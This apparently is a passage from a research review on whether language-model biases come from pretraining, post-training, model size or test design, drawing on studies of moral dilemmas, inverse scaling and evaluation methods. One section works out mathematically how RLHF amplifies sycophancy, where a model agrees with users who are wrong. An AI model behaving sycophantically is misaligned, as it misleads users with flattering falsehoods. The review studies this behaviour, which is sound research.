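A better way to handle random answers is to fine-tune the same base model for two different purposes. If both versions can answer the questions and only one is biased, the ability to answer can't explain the bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made such a comparison in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

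Four chat models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) and a representative sample of 285 Americans first responded to 22 dilemmas. On the dilemmas that set a moral rule against the greater good, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or tendency to favor doing nothing over acting, than people did.

The other dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, as when someone hates a job that helps a lot of people and has to decide whether to quit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they only had to carry on.

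Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found a bias in the models that people barely have. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also answer no when asked whether you should stay on the call, so its advice depends on the wording. On dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

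To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers made by fine-tuning Llama on people's answers in psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat model had strong omission and yes–no biases and the other two did not.

Centaur is the most informative of the three. The base model's lack of bias might be another case of a model not really answering the question, but that is much less likely for Centaur, whose fine-tuning consisted entirely of answering questions like these. Centaur started from the same pretraining as the chat model and came out without the biases, so pretraining can't have made them inevitable. In cross-tuning, the base model mattered more than the instruction data, but here the base model was the same and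 whether the bias appeared depended on the fine-tuning.

However, Centaur learned to imitate people, who don't have much of a yes–no bias, and this training may have removed a tendency that the base model had. The comparison also covers only one model family and treats all of Meta's post-training as one step. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior had caused the biases, and he criticized relying on people's ratings of responses. He may be right, but the example responses in SFT could have had the same effect. Cheung and colleagues conclude only that the biases "likely" arise from fine-tuning for chatbot applications.

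It is also unclear what the chat models had learned. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that "no" can win for three reasons: the model rejects the proposal, it favors the word "no", or it favors the place where "no" appears among the options. To separate the last two, Huang printed the options in both orders. If $d_1$ is the gap between the two wordings when "yes" comes first, and $d_2$ the gap when "no" comes first, then

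$$\text{word} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest gap of the 23 model configurations tested. The gap was -0.91 with "yes" first, on a scale where -1 is the strongest possible pull toward "no". Of this, -0.70 came from the word and -0.21 from its position. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model had no measurable preference for rejecting a proposal. By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a gap of only -0.08 but leaned toward approval by 0.42 with neutral labels.

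Huang tested no base models, so these results don't affect the claim that the bias comes from fine-tuning. They do make it less clear that the bias has anything to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar lean toward "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. If Llama has the same kind of bias, post-training may have made it favor the word "no", which would be easier to fix than a moral outlook.

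### How preference training amplifies a tendency

Maier's suspicion about ratings raises the question of how ratings could produce a bias that nobody wanted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for one tendency, agreeing with a user who is wrong.

In RLHF, the developer wants responses that the reward model scores highly, but doesn't want the model to drift too far from where it started. For a given prompt, training therefore looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ over responses $y$ that maximize

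$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for a response and $\pi_0$ is the base policy, meaning the model's probabilities before this training. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, so a small $\beta$ lets the reward change the model a lot. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter $\beta$ for the reciprocal of this number.)

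To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best solution, and ideal preference training reweights the responses the model already gave.

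Now suppose that every response that agrees with the mistaken user earns the same reward, and every response that corrects the user earns a reward lower by $\Delta$. If the model agreed with probability $p$ before training, its new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If a base model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.43. A $\Delta/\beta$ of 1 multiplies those odds by 2.72, which raises the agreement rate to 54%. A $\Delta/\beta$ of 2 raises it to 76%.

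Even a modest preference among the raters can do this. Reward models usually assume that the gap in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. A gap of 1 in favor of the agreeable response means that raters choose it in 73% of comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, that gap raises the model's rate of agreeable responses from 30% to 54%, and halving $\beta$ raises it to 76% with the same raters.

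Real responses don't all earn the same reward. In general, agreement on a given prompt rises exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among agreeing responses than among the others. When $\beta$ is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards, but when $\beta$ is small, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate the average. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. Corrections have the higher average reward, and with $\beta = 10$ agreement falls from 30% to 29%, but with $\beta = 1$ it rises from 30% to 71%.

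Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts.

To test whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimization, researchers sampled several responses per prompt from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the rest. A version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. This is slightly surprising because the reward favored correction on most prompts. The prompts where it favored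 agreement may have had larger gaps, or the SFT model may have been less certain of its answers on them, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In theory, a developer can stop agreement from rising on a prompt by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response. In the simple case above, the right penalty is $\Delta$. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model as little as possible. However, they did not train a model with it, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

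### Created or brought out

In preference training, as in the formula for selecting characters, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. On a strict reading, preference training never creates a behavior and only amplifies what was already there. This seems to support the view that pretraining sets the behavior.

The requirement that a behavior have some probability before preference training is a weak one, because a language model gives almost every response some tiny probability. Suppose a model shows a behavior once in 1,000 responses. To raise that to one in two, the reward gap divided by $\beta$, $\Delta/\beta$, has to be 6.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap only needs to be 0.69, which corresponds to raters preferring the behavior two to one. A behavior that rare would probably not have appeared in the 504 treatment prompts that Itzhak and colleagues used for the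 certainty effect. A researcher comparing the models before and after preference training would therefore conclude that the training created the behavior, while by the formula it amplified the behavior about 500-fold. Both descriptions are accurate, and it is useful for a developer to know that a different set of ratings would have left the behavior rare.

The formula describes an ideal solution that real training doesn't reach. Training can reward only the responses that the model happens to produce during training, so very rare behaviors may never be rewarded. The formula also leaves out SFT, which trains a model to imitate responses whether or not the model would have written them. The biases in Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct appeared after instruction tuning alone, so reweighting by human ratings can't have produced them.

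Preference training usually starts from a checkpoint that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a tendency that raters amplify may have first appeared during SFT. To trace its origin, a researcher needs to know how often it appears at each checkpoint and what rewards responses receive with and without it.

Under the formula, for a fixed $\Delta/\beta$ that isn't too large, the reward changes a model's choices most when the model picks each option about half the time. If $\Delta/\beta$ is 1, a model that picks the sure $3,000 50% of the time will end up at 73%, while one that picks it 1% of the time will only reach 2.7%. Raters who reward the sure option a little more than the gamble are therefore enough to turn a base model that answers at random into a biased assistant, even if the base model had no hidden bias.

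## The case that model size decides

Most of the evidence that a behavior comes from pretraining or post-training is from comparisons of checkpoints of a single size. The cross-tuned models, for example, had 7 or 11 billion parameters. If model size decides the behavior, results at one size are a poor guide to the rest of the family, because a tendency may be absent in small models, strong in medium ones and absent again in the largest.

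As models grow, they predict text better in a very regular way, and their scores on most tests rise too. On some tests, however, larger models in a family do worse, which is called inverse scaling. These exceptions are the main reason to think that a bias measured at one size won't carry over to another.

### Larger models and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early and influential demonstration of how model size can affect behavior. Its 817 questions, on topics from health and law to superstition, are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A model might answer falsely because it has learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 gets a multiplication wrong, and a larger model should then do better. But it might also answer falsely because it has learned the text well, including the falsehoods people often write. Lin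 and colleagues called these imitative falsehoods and expected larger models to produce more of them.

Human judges rated the answers of the GPT-3 base models as follows:

| GPT-3 size | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The largest model was the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350M model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the 175B model predicted seven years of bad luck.

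The last column makes this look less like a loss of knowledge. An answer counts as true if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" is a true answer. True but uninformative answers fell from 22.8% at 350M to 2.2% at 175B, while answers that were both true and informative rose slightly. The small model was vaguer, not better informed about mirrors, and the large model replaced most of the vague answers with false ones. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where no model did significantly better than chance.

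Lin and colleagues also selected 437 of the questions by throwing out those that the 175B model consistently answered correctly, which makes that model look worse. On the other 380 questions, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.378 at 350M to 0.258 at 6.7B, then rose to 0.284 at 175B. The selection may explain the last step of the decline, but not the earlier ones. GPT-Neo/J, a model family that wasn't used in the selection, also became less truthful at its largest size. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions didn't cause the decline.

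Even in this experiment, the prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. The 175B model gave 58.1% true answers with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers and 12.5% with one that encouraged false answers. That gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, although many of the extra true answers were uninformative.

The trend soon reversed in newer families, and truthfulness on the multiple-choice version began to rise with size among the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind (the Gopher family) and OpenAI (the InstructGPT series). DeepMind had filtered Gopher's pretraining text more heavily for quality, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences. Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers were always present. Without that training, Anthropic's larger models were still less truthful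 than its smaller ones, so the effect of size on these misconceptions depended on post-training, at least in that family.

### A contest to find inverse scaling

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find out how common such trends are (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Contestants submitted tasks of at least 300 questions and showed how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. The organizers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to screen out tasks that only exploited some quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, and these people agreed with the contestants' answers at least 98% of the time.

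They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, because no task demonstrated convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners under four proposed causes:

| Proposed cause | Example | Error that becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior: memorized text overrides the prompt | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "fonder" |
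| Unwanted imitation: the model copies human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| Distractor task: the model solves an easier problem | Which of these is a beagle *not*: a dog or a pigeon? | "Dog" |
| Misleading examples: the solved examples in the prompt also fit a wrong rule | Was a bet wise, given its odds? | Judging by whether the bet won |

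These causes are plausible, but McKenzie and colleagues inferred them from the tasks and trends without testing them, for example by changing the pretraining text. They also acknowledge that the right answer to every question in the unwanted imitation task is "Yes", so a small model that always says "Yes" scores 100% without doing any logic. Most model families went from near 100% in small models to near zero in large ones, which may reflect a change in the preferred word as much as a change in reasoning.

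Larger models also tend to see more text, so McKenzie and colleagues used total training computation as their measure of scale. For one series of Anthropic base models, they also tested snapshots saved during training, which let them vary the amount of text a model had seen while keeping its number of parameters fixed. On three of the tasks, including the beagle questions, accuracy fell as training went on, whatever the size of the model. More text could therefore produce the same decline as more parameters. This supports a weaker version of the view, in which size matters because it helps a model learn its pretraining text, including the parts that lead to wrong answers. The superstition about mirrors would then come from pretraining, and size would affect how well the model learns it.

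Post-training also changed some of the trends. One winning task required the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any typos. Larger models were more likely to correct the typos, and this trend was stronger in two model series fine-tuned to be helpful or to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF reversed the inverse trend on common misconceptions, and other work in which RLHF made models favor liberal political answers, more strongly as size increased.

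### Why a mid-sized model can do worst

The bet task, called Hindsight Neglect, is the easiest to work through. In one question, David can play a game in which he has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. Did he make the right decision? The expected value of the game is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70$$

so the right answer is no. He was lucky.

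Ten solved examples come before the question. In one, a man wins a bet with an expected value of $173.50, and the answer is yes. In another, a man loses $900 on a terrible bet, and the answer is no. All ten answers are correct, but two rules fit them equally well: "yes if the odds were good" and "yes if he won". In the final question David wins a bad bet, so the first rule gives no and the second gives yes.

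Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on this task. PaLM is a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in the contest. Accuracy was 46.7% at 1B, 20.0% at 8B, 44.8% at 62B and 88.3% at 540B. They suggest that the 1B model can't use either rule and guesses; that the 8B model can identify who won, so it follows the wrong rule and consistently fails; and that the 540B model can weigh the odds and ignores the outcome.

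A little algebra shows why the scores in between are hard to read. Suppose a model follows the odds on a share $t$ of the questions, follows the outcome on a share $d$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$A = t + \frac{1 - t - d}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - d}{2}$$

For the 8B model, $t - d$ is -0.60, so under this assumption the model follows the outcome on at least 60% of the questions. For the 540B model, $t - d$ is 0.77. For the 1B and 62B models, $t - d$ is close to zero, but a model gets a value near zero whether it always guesses or uses each rule half the time. A researcher who tested only these two sizes would conclude that size made no difference, even though the 62B model may behave very differently from the 1B model.

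There is some evidence for this explanation. With one extra solved example in the prompt, the 62B model scored 61.3%. When that example included written-out reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering, it scored 90.8%, so it could use the odds but often didn't. The same change raised the 8B model's score from 14.0% to only 56.5%. Still, Wei and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis and ran no experiment to isolate it.

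### How many trends reversed

Wei and colleagues classify six of the 11 prize tasks as U-shaped in PaLM, meaning that accuracy fell and then rose again as the models grew. Four still got worse with size, and one improved throughout. This is good evidence against extrapolating from the scores of small models, but on four of the six U-shaped tasks, the 540B model still scored below the 1B model.

The 1B model is also hard to compare with the others, because it was trained on only 40 billion tokens and they were trained on 780 billion. On three of the six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, accuracy rises all the way from 8B to 540B, so the initial fall in the U-shaped curve depends on the 1B model alone. The fall is probably real for Hindsight Neglect, at least, because it also appears in models from Anthropic and DeepMind.

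The prompt could also change the direction of the trend. In a task that redefines familiar symbols, such as setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit, accuracy fell from 71.5% at 1B to 44.1% at 540B. With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1% between the same sizes. One example turned all four remaining inverse trends flat or U-shaped.

GPT-4's results were also mixed. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. It did worse than every GPT-3 model on the altered quotations. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors, since OpenAI may have changed much more than the model's size.

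### Human errors in logic

The prize tasks mix human mistakes with errors people rarely make, such as missing the word "not". In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) studied syllogisms, where psychologists have measured human errors in detail. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. For example, if all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. There are 64 types, depending on the quantifiers ("all", "some", "no", "some are not") and the order of the terms.

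Eisape and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on every type, using 30 different sets of words for each. All four were base models, so post-training can't explain the differences between them. They prompted each model to think step by step and choose a conclusion. The human answers came from an earlier experiment with 139 people.

On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. Accuracy generally rose with size, although the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest. Some errors that are common among people nearly disappeared in the larger models. For example, "some B are A" and "no B are C" imply that some A are not C, but people do barely better than chance on this type, while the two largest models did much better.

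Other errors remained. When the premises run from A to B and from B to C, people prefer conclusions that run from A to C, even when the order makes no logical difference. All four models showed the same preference somewhat more strongly than people did, and its strength didn't clearly change with model size.

Certain fallacies became slightly more common in larger models. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", the only valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists. Only 3% of people gave that answer. Most confidently concluded that no artists are chemists, but some of the chemists may be artists. On this type of problem, the models' accuracy was low at every size and could fall as models grew. So within one family and one kind of test, size reduced one human error, left another about the same and made a third somewhat worse.

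The claim that large models are more logical than people does not hold for the other 37 types, where the right answer is that nothing follows. The models almost never gave this answer. People also avoid it, but much less than the models did. If the best model scored zero on these types, its accuracy over all 64 would be about 32%. The prompt made the problem worse, and Eisape and colleagues describe another way of asking that does get the models to answer that nothing follows.

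They then ran the same test on Llama 2, where accuracy rose only modestly from 7B to 70B and stayed near the human level. They treat this result as preliminary because they couldn't tune the test for Llama in the same way. Still, it suggests that the size at which one model family overcomes an error may not be enough for another.

### Splitting size in two

A large chat model has more parameters than a small one during both pretraining and post-training, so comparing the two finished models can't separate the effects of size at each stage. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduces emulated fine-tuning, a method that can separate them, at least approximately.

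The method starts from the idea that post-training changes the probability of each possible next token, and that the change is a quantity one can measure in a small model and add to a large one. Let $N$ be the size whose pretraining we want and $M$ the size whose post-training we want. For a next token $y$, given the text so far,

$$\log \tilde{\pi}(y) = \log \pi^{N}_{\text{base}}(y) + \left[\log \pi^{M}_{\text{chat}}(y) - \log \pi^{M}_{\text{base}}(y)\right] - \log Z$$

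The bracket is the change that post-training made at size $M$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In ideal preference training, the bracket equals the reward divided by $\beta$, apart from a constant. The method therefore takes the reward implicit in one pair of models and applies it to a base model of another size.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model understands that the user wants a place but doesn't know which one. The large base model has the knowledge, but it may continue with the year instead. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

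| Next word | Large base | Small base | Small chat | Small chat / small base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| Boston | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The small models contribute the preference for a place over a year, and the large base model contributes the preference for Paris over Boston. None of the three models on its own gives Paris a probability close to 79%.

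Mitchell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7B parameters and the large ones had 33B to 180B. They generated answers to 256 everyday requests and to 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 then judged how factual the answers were and how likely a critical user would be to find them satisfying.

Factual accuracy mostly followed the size of the pretrained model. A large base model combined with small-scale post-training achieved nearly 70% of the factuality gain from the small chat model to the large one. Helpfulness mostly followed the size at which post-training took place, so a small base model combined with large-scale post-training tended to gain more in helpfulness than in factuality.

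GPT-4 and human raters agreed on whether an answer contained any factual error in only 61% of 100 cases. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so the human raters may have been less accurate than GPT-4.

A more basic limitation is that the addition assumes that size and post-training don't interact in their effect on the log-probabilities. An emulated model can show how the small model's post-training would change a large base model's answers, but not what the large model would have learned from the same training. This calls for caution, because preference training's effect on mathematics reversed in the largest Tülu 3 model.

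The experiment also didn't measure cognitive biases, which leaves open which of the two sizes they follow. A misconception about mirrors might follow the size of the base model, as factual accuracy does, while a habit of deferring to the user might follow the size at which post-training took place.

### Many biases across many models

Most of these results concern a few tasks or one type of reasoning. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight cognitive biases in 45 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma, OLMo 2, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. They wrote 220 scenarios with the help of psychologists, varied the details and the amount of background in each, and collected about 2.9 million responses. The average share of responses consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

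Larger models tended to be less biased, but it is hard to tell by how much. According to the abstract, a size above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but in the introduction 39.5% is the largest reduction in bias. The abstract's version would mean that size often makes no difference or increases bias, while the introduction's is compatible with an improvement almost everywhere. Neither gives the number of biases that fall, rise or stay flat as models grow.

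Two Microsoft models in the study allow a small count of this kind. Knipper and colleagues score resistance to bias from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Bias | Phi-3.5-mini | phi-4 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.262 | 0.822 |
| Prospect theory (avoiding losses) | 0.513 | 0.743 |
| Availability | 0.782 | 0.950 |
| Representativeness | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| Anchoring | 0.536 | 0.680 |
| Overattribution | 0.383 | 0.486 |
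| Confirmation | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Interpretation | 0.668 | 0.624 |

The larger model is less biased on six of the eight biases, about the same on confirmation bias, and slightly more biased on interpretation, the habit of reading an ambiguous situation as good or bad. The improvements range from 0.10 to 0.56, so an average would hide how much they vary. But phi-4 is also a newer model, and Microsoft trained the two on different data, so the differences can't be attributed to size.

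The wider comparison has the same problem, because its 45 models come from different companies and generations, and some are reasoning models. Small chat models may also behave as they do because they were distilled from larger ones.

The scoring also makes the trend harder to interpret. A response counts against a model only if it matches the biased answer, so an irrelevant reply counts as resistance to bias. This could make a weak model look unbiased, much as vagueness made the smallest GPT-3 model look truthful. Some supposedly biased answers may also be reasonable. In one example, the model is told about an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes, and has to say which is the therapist. Choosing the person in dress clothes counts as bias, but electricians are more likely to wear overalls. A larger model that has learned this would get a worse score for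 using it.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems that show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse than smaller ones, in families that include Llama models from 1B to 405B. These problems make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On them, smaller Llama models score 48 to 68% and larger ones 41 to 54%. The paper describes the effect as very large, but measuring it only on problems where larger models had already done worse exaggerates the difference. The share of problems is more useful, and it suggests that inverse scaling is a minority pattern on standard tests.

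Researchers have since extended the idea from parameter count to the amount of computation a model uses when answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as this computation increases. A reasoning model's bias score may therefore depend on how long the model reasons before answering as well as on its size.

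## The case that the test or the labels produce the difference

Some scores in the comparisons so far measured something other than the behavior in question. On the decoy test, davinci scored about -0.15 because it almost always picked the last option. The smallest GPT-3 model looked truthful because its answers were vague. Skeptics suspect that many of the differences researchers attribute to pretraining, post-training or size come instead from tests that measure different things in different models, or from checkpoints that don't match their labels.

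### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

After "The keys to the cabinet", English needs "are", not "is". To find out whether a model has learned this, a researcher can give it those five words and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or can quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Asking is a harder test because the model also has to understand the question and report the answer.

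Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods. They call the answer to such a question a metalinguistic judgment. For a pair of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the direct method multiplies the probabilities of the words in each sentence:

$$P(s) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

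The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the metalinguistic version, the prompt contains the two sentences, numbered, and a question about which is better English. The model passes if it gives the right number the higher probability.

Hu and Levy used 735 grammar pairs of this kind. They also had models finish 606 sentences, 222 of which came from news stories too recent to be in the training data. For another 395 sentences, the models chose the more plausible ending. For example, an archer is more likely to release an arrow than an interview. Hu and Levy worded the metalinguistic prompt for each task in three ways. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models.

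The direct method nearly always gave the best score. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when the prompt showed both sentences at once than when it showed one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge.

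A model can also score higher when asked than when judged by its probabilities. In a small follow-up in Chinese, davinci-003 picked the better sentence 60% of the time when judged by its probabilities and 80% of the time when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that the probability test gave the model too little Chinese context before the sentence began.

Comparisons between base and chat models may mislead because post-training includes a lot of practice at answering questions. A chat model could beat its base model on a grammar quiz without having learned any grammar since pretraining. The experiment doesn't test this, because five of its six models were already instruction-tuned.

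The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between what a language model knows and how it performs. People make slips when tired or rushed, and can correct them given more time. A language model computes its next-word probabilities the same way every time, so on his account its errors show what it doesn't know. Hu and Levy reply that solved examples in the prompt, or written-out reasoning, can correct a model's errors, which suggests that the model already had the information.

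I'm inclined

 to choose B, a chat model might write, even though the probabilities at the start of its reply favored C. Which of the two counts as its answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know what pretraining left in the model has good reason to read the probabilities, while someone who plans to deploy the assistant needs to know what it writes.

### Harder tests hurt small models more

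Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that a demanding test would lower small models' scores more than large models' scores, which would distort the comparison between sizes. The idea comes from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name, so a test that requires speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank call such extra requirements task demands.

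They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. Each ability had a harder and an easier test:

| Ability | Harder test | Easier test | Does the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the correct answer with the tempting one | Not significantly |
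| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask for the most likely word | Read the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For tests scored as right or wrong, the demand gap is the difference between the two accuracies on the log-odds scale:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_{\text{easy}}}{1-a_{\text{easy}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{hard}}}{1-a_{\text{hard}}}$$

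Suppose a small model scores 60% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, while a large model scores 90% and 80%. The gap between the tests, in log-odds, is 1.79 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one. A researcher would report that size adds 60 percentage points if they used only the hard test, but 30 if they used only the easy one.

The gap also shrank during training. Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction, and on both, the ability appeared at an earlier checkpoint with the easier test. The results were less uniform across model families. In Pythia the gap stayed roughly flat as models grew, and on grammar the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance whenever they were prompted with a question.

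Guessing could account for part of the result on digit patterns. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among $m$ listed options on the rest. It scores $k$ when it has to write the answer and $k + (1-k)/m$ when it can choose from the list, so

$$\text{gap} = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{k(m-1)}\right)$$

With four options, a model that knows 10% of the answers has a gap of 1.47, and one that knows 80% has a gap of 0.35. The gap shrinks as the model improves, even though neither model has any hidden ability. This effect can't explain the results on grammar, where both tests offer two choices, or on word prediction, where both tests measure the probability of the same word. Those two results are therefore better evidence that task demands matter.

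The trick questions show how an easier test can mislead. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. When Hu and Frank compared only these two kinds of answer, large models assigned much higher probability to the tempting one, and small models assigned slightly higher probability to the correct one. But the small models assigned much higher probability to answers that were neither, so the comparison is misleading as evidence of inverse scaling.

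The test format can also determine whether a researcher dates the same knowledge to early or late pretraining. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could first produce facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could do so in sentence completion by 70,000 training steps, in multiple choice by 99,000, and in a negated form of multiple choice only by 868,000.

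If the format were the only obstacle, a model that could give a fact in one format should give it in another as soon as it could handle that format. This happened for 72.3% of the facts tested in multiple choice, but only 31.9% of those tested in sentence completion. So some of the knowledge may be tied to a format, and a model that gives a fact on an easy test may not be able to use it elsewhere.

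### When the first token is not the answer

In a logit readout, researchers usually compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the first token of the reply, and take the most likely letter as the answer. This suits base models, but it can give the wrong result for a chat model, which may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked how often the most likely first letter matched the written answer in six chat models. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and shuffled the answer options ten times. To read the survey replies, they trained a classifier that agreed with human labels 99% of the time. On the survey questions, the two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7B Llama 2 chat model. On MMLU, they found:

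| Chat model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

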